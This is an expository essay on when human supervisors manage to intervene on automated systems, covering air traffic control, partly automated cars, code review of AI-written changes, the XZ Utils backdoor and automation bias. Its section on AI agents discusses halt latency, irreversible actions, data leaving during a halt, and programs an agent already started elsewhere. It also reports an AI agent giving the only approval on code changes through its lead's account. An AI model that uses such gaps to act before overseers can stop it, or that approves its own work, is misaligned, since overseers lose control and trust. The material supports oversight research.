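A skilled supervisor still has to choose when to act. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots pick their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with air traffic controllers stepping in only for exceptions. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) tested the controllers' new role before anyone had built the system. They gathered four controllers, a pilot and an airline flight dispatcher around a mock radar picture and gave them rules adapted from the proposal.

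In the incident Dekker and Woods describe in most detail, two streams of traffic cross, and one aircraft loses its radio and stops reporting its altitude just after starting to climb. The participants disagreed about where it would go. Some expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, while others thought it might continue to its home base, where its airline could repair it.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others replied that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. The group then considered three milder options:

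- Every pilot could announce each maneuver in advance, but the messages would swamp a controller who was already busy.
- The controllers could direct only the aircraft at the front, but might steer them into the path of those behind.
- They could broadcast a warning about the silent aircraft, but they had little to say because nobody knew what it would do.

The discussion ended with the controllers leaving the pilots to sort it out. One controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

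Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for air traffic controllers. If controllers intervene early, they don't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they must restrict many of them on weak evidence. Waiting gives them better evidence but less time, and they must then give detailed instructions to aircraft that are already in difficulty. An alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to set the threshold, and the alarm will often go off too early or too late.

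The double bind complicates the rule for when a sensible reviewer should say no. Under that rule, the reviewer weighs the evidence against two fixed downsides. When the system is already acting, the evidence improves while the supervisor waits, but intervening becomes harder and less likely to succeed. The best moment to act may therefore come before the supervisor can be confident that anything is wrong.

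Experience may not help much either, because a controller who intervenes early never finds out whether the pilots would have managed alone. Dekker and Woods suggest, based on conversations with practitioners, that controllers may intervene earlier after a close call, drift back to waiting, and intervene earlier again only after the next one.

The study can't show how often the double bind occurs, because it involved six people, unfamiliar rules and an incident designed to be difficult, and the controllers were supervising human pilots. But the participants had no hard time limit and could discuss the problem with colleagues, so they struggled under easier conditions than a controller would face at work.

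### Drivers who see the danger and still wait

Experiments with partly automated cars test whether people act in time when the need to act is much more obvious. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car then approached a stationary object that it would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers tested, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

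*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the same drives in more detail. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, and a safety driver hidden in the back seat helped to control it. The object was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from a crest about 11 seconds away, but the vehicle in front soon hid it again. That vehicle then suddenly changed lanes, revealing the object about 60 m ahead. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² from 70 km/h takes 27 m, so drivers had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. They could also steer around the object.

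Time was short, but most drivers avoided the object. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from looking surprised to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. All of the drivers had been told, in classroom training or written instructions, that they might have to intervene for objects in the lane. Yet 95% of those who crashed said after the drive that they had expected the car to act.

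Many regulators and manufacturers try to keep drivers ready by requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel. In this experiment, 30 drivers had to hold the wheel and 46 didn't, and the requirement changed neither the crash rate nor how quickly drivers responded. Reminders kept their eyes on the road, but watching an obstacle doesn't help a driver who believes the car will deal with it. These drivers noticed the object but took too long to decide whether to intervene.

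All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. But drivers rated their trust after the test, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may explain the crash by saying they trusted the car. Some drivers may also have reasonably chosen to run over the garbage bag, but that would not explain the similar crash rate for the inflatable car.

Misplaced trust may not be necessary for a late response. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, told 48 drivers in a simulator that the automation could not respond to any hazard. It kept the car in its lane at 30 mph, and the driver had to do everything else. Drivers looked at the real hazards about as early with the automation on as when driving by hand, but they acted on them later. The times in this table are relative to the moment when a possible hazard became a real one, for example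 when a pedestrian stepped into the road:

| Hazard | First action, driving by hand | First action, automation on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 seconds before | 0.39 seconds after | 0.97 seconds |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 1.05 seconds |

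A one-second delay would use up about a third of the 2.9 seconds in the braking example. People driving by hand were also more likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the road and stopped. A driver in control can respond to a vague worry by easing off the accelerator, which takes almost no effort. With the automation on, drivers had to override it and then switch it back on, so they had a reason to wait until they were certain of the danger.

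Lee and colleagues told the drivers to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, which probably added to this reluctance. The drivers also met a real or potential hazard about once a minute, which should have kept them more alert than an uneventful motorway would. The experiment is therefore better evidence that automation delays action than of how long the delay is in everyday driving.

### Crashes with the hazard in view

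Crash records show what happened when drivers on public roads failed to intervene. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Tesla's Autopilot for several years. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.

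For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 150 m in five seconds, and that is the distance from a hazard at which comfortable braking has to begin. So in 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver at that speed would have seen the hazard before the car should have started to slow down. But among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

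Autopilot rarely gave useful notice that it was about to fail. Earlier in the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than a second before the crash. A driver travelling at 108 km/h who braked hard with one second left would still hit the obstacle at 79 km/h. In many of these cases, the driver's hands were on the wheel, as Tesla required.

Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls on driver attention, and the regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation the following April. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what the system could do. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role.

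The 82% figure comes only from crashes, so it doesn't measure the share of Autopilot's failures that drivers miss. Drivers who took over in time, possibly a great many, don't appear in the data. Drivers without automation also hit obstacles in plain view, and the investigation didn't compare how often the two groups did so. The records do show that in most of these crashes the driver had enough time to intervene but didn't.

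Some drivers intervened without realizing what they had switched off. In another 55 crashes, the driver had apparently canceled the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds later. The pilots at Nagoya had a related problem because they were pushing against an autopilot they hadn't disconnected. A supervisor needs to know which parts of a system keep running after a veto.

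Newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also handles turns and traffic lights under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million cars after 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes. Some cars had reportedly driven through red lights, sometimes after stopping completely. Others had moved into a lane of oncoming traffic, apparently giving the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

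These errors differ from the Autopilot crashes because no hazard exists until the car creates one. A driver waiting at a red light has no reason to expect the car to set off. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it travels 4 m in the first two seconds. The driver can stop it quickly at such a low speed, but only if they notice at once. A driver whose car crosses into oncoming traffic at 80 km/h may have no time at all. NHTSA is examining whether such unexpected maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision", and its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla about the warnings that drivers receive.

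Poor visibility can affect the machine and its supervisor at the same time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD, which relies entirely on cameras, didn't detect that its view had deteriorated, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Glare can also dazzle the driver, who may therefore be least able to intervene when the system fails. By Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

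Both FSD inquiries are based on complaints, media stories and crash reports, so they can't show how often FSD makes these errors or how often drivers correct them. The inquiry documents raise concerns but contain no finding of a defect.

### Why airline crews do better

Airline crews routinely rescue automated systems. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., NASA, 2019) cites an estimate that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Fewer than one in a million flights has a fatal accident, so almost all of these malfunctions end safely. Safety statistics usually record the rare failures but not the successes, which makes human supervisors look worse than they are.

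But the 20% counts the malfunctions that crews dealt with, many of them presumably minor. It isn't a catch rate, because nobody knows how many others crews missed without consequence. A broken component also differs from a wrong autopilot decision, because the aircraft can often detect the broken component and alert the crew.

Airline crews usually have more time to intervene than drivers, because a car is always close to something it could hit. An airliner at 10,000 m that starts losing height at 10 m/s takes almost 17 minutes to reach sea level. At 100 m above the ground, the same rate of descent leaves ten seconds. The crew at Nagoya was close to landing, so it had little time to work out what the autopilot was doing.

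Alarms help supervisors notice a problem sooner, and training helps them decide more quickly how to respond. Pilots practice emergencies in simulators and have checklists for many known faults, and a second pilot can fly while the first works on the problem. Drivers typically supervise alone and may never have practiced taking over from a failing system.

Pilots also have a better idea of what the automation is about to do. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes the cockpit display that shows which mode the autopilot is in. Airlines train pilots to know the sequence of modes, so a missing or unexpected change can reveal an error before the aircraft has gone far off course. Barshi, a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, recommends that supervisors maintain "proper paranoia", which means always being ready for a reliable machine to misbehave without warning.

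Time doesn't help a crew that never notices the error. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. Barshi attributes this partly to the pilots' probable failure to recognize that the autopilot was still holding a fixed heading and hadn't switched to the programmed route. They had hours to correct the course. The autopilot was doing what its current mode required, so it had no fault to report. The trained pilots who consented to bad clearances in Olson and Sarter's simulator had a similar difficulty.

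### AI agents and the point of no return

An AI agent has no single stopping distance. Each action has its own deadline, which depends mostly on what the action affects and what copies exist:

| Agent's action | When it becomes hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|
| Edits a file in a system that keeps every earlier version | Usually not for months |
| Deletes a file that is in last night's backup | When the backup expires, though today's work is lost at once |
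| Sends an email | Within seconds, if the mail program delays sending, and otherwise at once |
| Publishes a secret access key | As soon as somebody copies it |
| Deletes a database that has no backup | At once |

The first two deadlines leave enough time for ordinary human review. With the last, a person can prevent the harm only by stopping the action before it begins. A user who watches commands as they run and plans to interrupt the bad ones is therefore well protected against a clumsy edit but has almost no protection against an irreversible deletion.

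Agents can also act faster than people can read. If an agent issues a command every second and a person needs five seconds to understand each one, the person is four minutes behind after five minutes. Bainbridge made the same point about control computers, arguing that a person can't check a faster machine's decisions one by one as it makes them, and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

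In practice, users often leave an agent running and look in occasionally. Suppose errors occur at random moments, the user checks every T minutes, each error stays reversible for w minutes, and the user needs r minutes to understand and stop the problem. As long as w is between r and T + r, the chance of a check in time is

(w − r) / T.

If a user checks every 20 minutes, an error stays reversible for five minutes, and responding takes one minute, the chance of checking in time to reverse the error is 20%. If the user recognizes only half of the errors at that check, the catch rate is 10%. Checking every four minutes would always leave enough time to reverse this kind of error, but the user would still catch only half. Later checks don't help with an action that nobody can undo.

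The formula also assumes the error is visible at the next check. If an agent silently stops making backups, the user may not find out until they need one, weeks after they could have fixed the problem.

AI developers must also be able to intervene in time, but on a larger scale. For example, a developer might run many agents at once and have a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

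The 35 seconds covers only the halt itself. If someone takes two minutes to notice a problem and three more to decide to halt the job, the whole response takes up to 5 minutes and 35 seconds. Halving the halt time would shorten that by only about 5%. Faster detection, or a clear rule about who may order a halt, could save much more.

In the 35 seconds after the order, a thousand agents that each act once a second could take 35,000 more actions, and a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second could send 3.5 gigabytes out of the company. Stopping a model's output doesn't bring that data back, and it may not stop a program that the model has already started on another computer.

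A developer can give its supervisors more time by training models without live internet access, because the models then have fewer ways to do something irreversible. If a harmful command damages only restorable files inside the training environment, a halt order several minutes later may still be in time.

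## Which defects code reviewers find and which they miss

Code reviewers can usually see the whole change and take their time, but they still miss serious defects. Short deadlines and incomplete descriptions therefore can't be the only reasons people miss errors.

### What the reviewer sees and what approval does

Programmers call a proposed change a pull request. It has a description by its author and a diff, which shows the added and removed lines with a little of the surrounding code. Reviewers can comment on individual lines, ask for revisions or approve. Somebody then merges the change, which means adding it to the shared code.

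Automated tests usually run before the merge. Each test compares the code's output on a chosen input with the expected result, so passing tests show only that the code handles the cases somebody thought to test. When an AI agent wrote the change, the tests may not run until after human review. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), GitHub by default doesn't run its automated workflows on an agent's pull request until a person has reviewed the code and clicked a button to allow them.

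*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the rules at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji was the technical lead. A change could enter the main version only if someone other than its author had approved it and the required tests had passed on exactly that version. GitHub recorded which account approved each change and when, but not whether anyone had read it. Over two weeks in October 2026, 263 changes met these conditions. For 71 of them (27%), an AI agent submitted the only approval through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent, but no record shows which.

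### What reviewers comment on

In the formal code inspections of the 1970s, a group met to go through a program line by line. This took so much time that many organizations switched to lighter reviews, which colleagues do separately using a software tool.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied what these lighter reviews achieve at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing code, and 44% of managers and 44% of programmers ranked it first. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. About twice as many (29%) suggested improvements such as removing unused code or making the code easier to read. Most comments about defects concerned small logic errors, and only five of the 570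 comments concerned security.

Other researchers found a similar balance. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects that reviewers found in industrial and student projects. Most of those defects made the code harder to understand or change without affecting what it visibly did, according to Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that roughly 75% of review comments in the classic studies were about such problems. A later study of more than 1,400 revisions that reviewers prompted in two open-source projects also found a share of 75%, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

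Reviewers can often judge a name or layout from the diff alone, but to find a functional defect they have to work out what the program will do. Programmers at Microsoft said that finding defects required more understanding than anything else they wanted from a review. One senior developer had seen many reviews in which someone "commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues".

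These percentages aren't catch rates, though. If a change has nine unclear names and one wrong calculation, a perfect reviewer will make nine comments about names and one about function. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) suggests that code contains more minor problems than serious ones. Inspectors re-examined about 2.5 million lines of code and found 193 logic faults and 958 breaches of coding standards. Most such breaches had been labelled "optional" in ordinary reviews, so the code's authors were less likely to fix them.

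*Rethinking Code Review* also cites a study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 54% of the reviews, reviewers approved changes containing bugs they had missed. Defects evidently often survive review, but this figure isn't a catch rate either, because it leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught.

### Planted security flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers had planted a security flaw that a reviewer could recognize from the displayed code alone. They didn't mention security until after the first review, when they told everyone that the change contained a security flaw and let those who had missed it look again.

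In both versions of the change, the program failed to check user input. One version inserted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could add instructions to it. This is SQL injection, one of the best-known security flaws. The other version accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

| Flaw | Found without a warning | Found by the end, including after the warning |
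|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| No limit on a number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |

The two flaws have the same cause and need similar fixes, but SQL injection produces a line of code that looks like a textbook example, while a missing limit produces no suspicious line for a reviewer to notice.

The warning helps separate the visible share, v, from the rejection rate, h. If we count everyone who eventually found the flaw as able to recognize it, v was 81% for SQL injection and 32% for the missing limit. Of those who could recognize the flaw, 80% reported SQL injection the first time and 67% reported the missing limit. Most of the gap between the flaws therefore came from whether reviewers could recognize them, and less from how hard they were looking.

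These estimates are rough, because the people who received the warning also got a second look at the code. The second look alone probably didn't help much. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug, which almost half of the participants missed, and none of them found it the second time.

Asking reviewers to look for security problems can help much more if the request comes before the review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line change with two flaws. The program wrote users' passwords to an error log in readable form and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

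| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the passwords in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 46% | 68% |

Several unprompted reviewers explained that they had been thinking about other things, such as the structure of the code. The checklists made no significant difference, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. Some reviewers lacked the knowledge to recognize the problem, and asking them about it doesn't give them that knowledge.

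Reviewers asked to concentrate on security might miss more defects of other types in real code. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers had removed all the other defects they knew of.

People looking for flaws may also report some that don't exist. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application that had seven known ones. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have needed less evidence before reporting a flaw.

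### Wrong lines, missing checks and code outside the change

Suppose an online shop adds a function for refunds, and the reviewer sees these new lines:

```
+ def refund(order, amount):
+     if amount < order.total:
+         raise ValueError("Refund is larger than the order")
+     send_payment(order.customer, amount)
```

The code has three defects, and each makes different demands on the reviewer.

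- A wrong line. The sign in the second line should be `>`. As written, the function refuses partial refunds and allows refunds that are too large. The reviewer can spot this by comparing the condition with the error message below it.
- A missing check. Nothing keeps track of earlier refunds, so a customer can claim back the full price twice. The reviewer has to think of a line that isn't there.
- A fault that depends on code outside the change. `send_payment` is in another file and expects an amount in cents, but the shop stores its order totals in dollars. A customer who is owed $20 receives 20 cents. The reviewer can discover this only by opening the other file or by already knowing what is in it.

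Tests tend to catch incorrect lines first. Any test of an ordinary partial refund would expose the reversed sign. Exposing the missing check takes a test of repeated refunds, and anyone who thought to write one would probably have added the check too. Programmers also often replace a function like `send_payment` with a stand-in during tests to avoid moving real money, and such a test wouldn't reveal the confusion between dollars and cents.

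Good tests can therefore lower a reviewer's catch rate. Suppose a program has 100 defects: 60 wrong lines, 20 missing checks, and 20 faults that depend on outside code. A reviewer who catches 80% of the first kind, 20% of the second, and 5% of the third finds 53 defects. If tests first remove 50 of the wrong lines, the reviewer finds 13 of the remaining 50 defects, and the catch rate falls from 53% to 26%. People who rely on the review to catch what the tests missed may then overestimate how much it catches.

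Reviewers sometimes look beyond the diff. Farrag examined 92,042 comments people made on agent-written changes and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the project outside the change. In one, the reviewer recommended a function that the project already had and used more often. The true share is probably higher, since Farrag's matching software missed many references. Such comments were more common in larger projects, where a single change shows a smaller part of the whole.

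Whether a reviewer finds a fault of this type depends heavily on how well they know the rest of the code. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly in that it was deeper and more detailed. Farrag also cites research linking a lack of expertise among a module's reviewers to more defects after release. At Bashi AI, both engineers who reviewed agents' work told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff.

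### Large changes and busy reviewers

A reviewer with half an hour can spend 18 seconds on each line of a 100-line change but less than two seconds on each line of a 1,000-line change. A large change also tends to involve more files, including some the reviewer doesn't know.

The research Farrag reviews only partly fits this. In one study, the share of useful comments fell as changes touched more files. In another, larger changes led to more revisions during review. Both are plausible, because a larger change gives reviewers more to comment on even if they examine each line less closely. Neither result measures the share of defects that reviewers found. Other studies link reviewers' workload and experience to review quality, and find more defects after release in code that received less review.

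Coding agents can quickly increase reviewers' workload. During 2.7 weeks in autumn 2026, the three-person team at Bashi AI merged 332 changes, not counting automatic updates of outside packages. Divided equally, that would be about eight reviews per person every working day. Manji describes one change, picked because it was close to the median for a subset of them, that altered 922 lines. A person reviewing eight changes of that size in an eight-hour day would have less than four seconds per line, even if they did no other work.

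### The XZ Utils backdoor

People also discover defects through their effects after review has failed. XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in it that could have given them access to many servers without a password.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstruct the attack on XZ Utils. One volunteer had maintained the project since 2009. The attacker joined in October 2021 and did useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressured the project through its mailing list. From 2022 the attacker had permission to change the shared code directly.

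An outside reviewer would have had little chance of seeing the backdoor. Most of it was in files that looked like test data for the compression software, which nobody can read by eye. The script that activated it was in the packages the attacker prepared for release, but not in the shared code that other programmers could inspect. Release packages often differ slightly from the shared code for legitimate reasons, so a difference alone wouldn't have looked suspicious. The attacker had also become one of the project's two maintainers, which left hardly anyone to review the code independently.

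Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a pre-release version of Linux were using an unusual amount of computing power. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also produced odd warnings. Freund traced both to a backdoor in XZ Utils before most Linux systems had adopted the affected versions. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

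Freund succeeded partly because the backdoor was slow. If it had run faster, the logins would have seemed normal. Nobody knows how many better-made backdoors have escaped notice. Detecting a defect by its consequences also requires someone who notices them and has a reason to report them. In the refund example, customers who received 20 cents would soon complain, but customers who received their money twice probably wouldn't.

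### How people review AI-written changes

Much of the recent research on AI-written changes uses AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests by coding agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests it examined. The share ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, and at least half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came within an hour. Separately, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests and 91.0% of human-written ones, after similar review times. Projects merged most of the accepted pull requests in both groups without revision.

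A rejection doesn't always mean that a reviewer found an error. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent-written changes reflected a clear failure by the agent. In some other cases, somebody else had already solved the problem.

Many agent-written changes receive no recorded review at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found none for 61% of them. Much of this reflects the habits of the projects that use agents, since the contrast largely disappears within projects that have changes of both kinds:

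| In the same projects | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Review by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| People's comments per 100 changes, excluding commands to software | 43 | 74 |

People took part in reviews of agent-written and human-written changes equally often, but they made about 40% fewer comments of their own on the agent-written ones. About a quarter of what they wrote on agent-written changes was instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failed test may never check whether the fix is right.

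A change with no recorded review may still have been read, because the developer who gave the agent its task may have checked the change before submitting it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes merged without a recorded review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written changes. Projects still merged agent-written changes faster than human-written ones in every month, perhaps partly because agents tend to submit smaller changes.

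Not all evidence suggests that people review AI-written code more lightly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers also seem to notice when an agent's description contradicts its code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 changes with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Such contradictions are relatively easy to catch because the reviewer can see both the description and the code.

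In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. They also said that before approving an AI-written change, they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations. But these are self-reports, and the smaller number of comments in Duma and colleagues' data suggests that practice may differ.

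*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that passing tests are weaker evidence when an agent has written both the code and the tests, because both may rest on the same mistaken assumption. An agent that wrongly treats `send_payment` as taking dollars will write a test that expects dollars. The test results can also be wrong. At Bashi AI, a script that merged changes once recorded failed tests as passed.

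### Defects found after merging

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged changes from popular projects for 30 days to see which ones needed a later fix. They used an AI model, which they had checked against human judgments, to decide whether a later change really repaired a defect in the earlier one. Of the changes from the same period, 3.7% of 2,012 agent-written ones and 2.3% of 4,063 human-written ones needed a fix. In projects with both kinds, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4.

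Agents may have introduced more defects, or reviewers may have caught fewer of them. If the two groups had started with the same number of defects, a drop in the catch rate from 50% to about 20% would produce the difference. The counts also leave out defects that nobody noticed within 30 days, such as a bug that lets customers claim a refund twice.

Reviewers would have had trouble predicting which agent-written changes would need a fix. The four features the researchers compared at merge time were nearly the same for changes that later needed a fix and those that didn't. Within a single project, however, changes that went through many more rounds of editing before merging were much more likely to need one.

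Farrag cites an analysis of review comments on AI-written changes in which the most frequent of 12 themes was whether the code worked correctly. This seems to break with the older pattern, but the analysis split maintainability among several themes, including refactoring, documentation and style, so correctness could rank first without making up most of the comments. The analysis also had no human-written changes for comparison.

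None of these studies planted known defects in AI-written changes, so they don't show directly which defects reviewers miss. The older pattern probably still holds, because reviewers see the same kind of diff and still have to notice which checks are missing and know the code outside the diff. Agents may make the problem worse, because an agent can easily write code that conflicts with a file it never opened, and the person who submits the change may not be able to explain it.

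Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed agent-written changes from December 2024 to mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. If newer agents write fewer wrong lines but still overlook checks and outside code, fewer defects will reach the reviewer, but the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them, as with better tests.

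## Errors that do not appear in any single proposal

A code reviewer who notices a missing check can send the change back. But if a coding agent never proposes a security update that the program needs, the program will stay vulnerable even if the reviewer judges every change correctly, because a veto can't supply a proposal that nobody made. A reviewer who judges proposals one at a time can also miss an unfair pattern across thousands of decisions, or harm that comes from several steps together. For errors like these, the visible share v is close to zero unless the reviewer has information from outside the proposal.

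### Problems the machine doesn't mention

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computerized aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the experiment, 80 students steered with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It stayed silent for six of the 100 events and gave false instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

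Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid still improved their overall performance. This table shows the average number of correct responses, with some figures worked out from the published totals:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
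|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid didn't announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with false instructions from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid was a success overall for this mix of events, but the totals don't show that students with the aid missed almost 14 times as many of the events it overlooked as students without it. On average, students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so they didn't miss events simply because they overrated it. Students who felt they could leave the monitoring to the aid tended to miss more.

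In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), and having a partner made no significant difference, though the partner was also busy with arithmetic problems. Training about automation bias reduced how often students followed false instructions but not how often they missed unannounced events. When the system is silent, people have no instruction to check and no particular moment to start checking. Stronger warnings may still help. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning that the computer could fail had no effect, but a more forceful one reduced over-reliance on the computer.

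### Cancers the computer left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found a similar pattern among professionals. They gave 20 film readers from British breast-screening centers 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The readers also saw the output of software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software had missed. Another 19 readers later judged the same images without the software. The table shows how often readers recalled the women with cancer for further tests:

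| What the software had marked | Recalled by readers with its output | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing | 21% | 46% |

The gap for unmarked cancers probably overstates the software's effect. The researchers didn't assign readers at random, and readers with the output also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the nine-point difference for correctly marked cancers from the 25-point difference for unmarked ones leaves about 16 points. Some of the cancers were also probably invisible on the images. Without the six most doubtful ones, readers recalled 33% of unmarked cancers with the output and 54% without it.

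Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some also saw an abnormality but took the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. That would have been reasonable, because all of them had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set contained nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, so a missing mark was much less reassuring. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had become more useful.

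In a later review of research on alerting systems, Alberdi et al. argue that "over-reliance" is a misleading name for several different mechanisms, and that better training, the usual response to such results, doesn't address all of them.

Omissions also account for most of the severe errors in medical advice from language models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared the recommendations of 24 AI systems with specialists' ratings of what doctors should do in real cases. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who vetoed every harmful recommendation but added nothing would therefore leave most of the severe errors in place.

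In a randomized study from the same research, 101 doctors wrote their own treatment plans, in some cases with help from an AI system. They often left out useful recommendations that the AI had made. Had they included them, the combined plans would have been better than those of either the doctors or the AI, which implies that the doctors had also thought of things the AI had missed. If doctors could only accept or reject the AI's plans, those contributions would be lost.

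### Options the reviewer never sees

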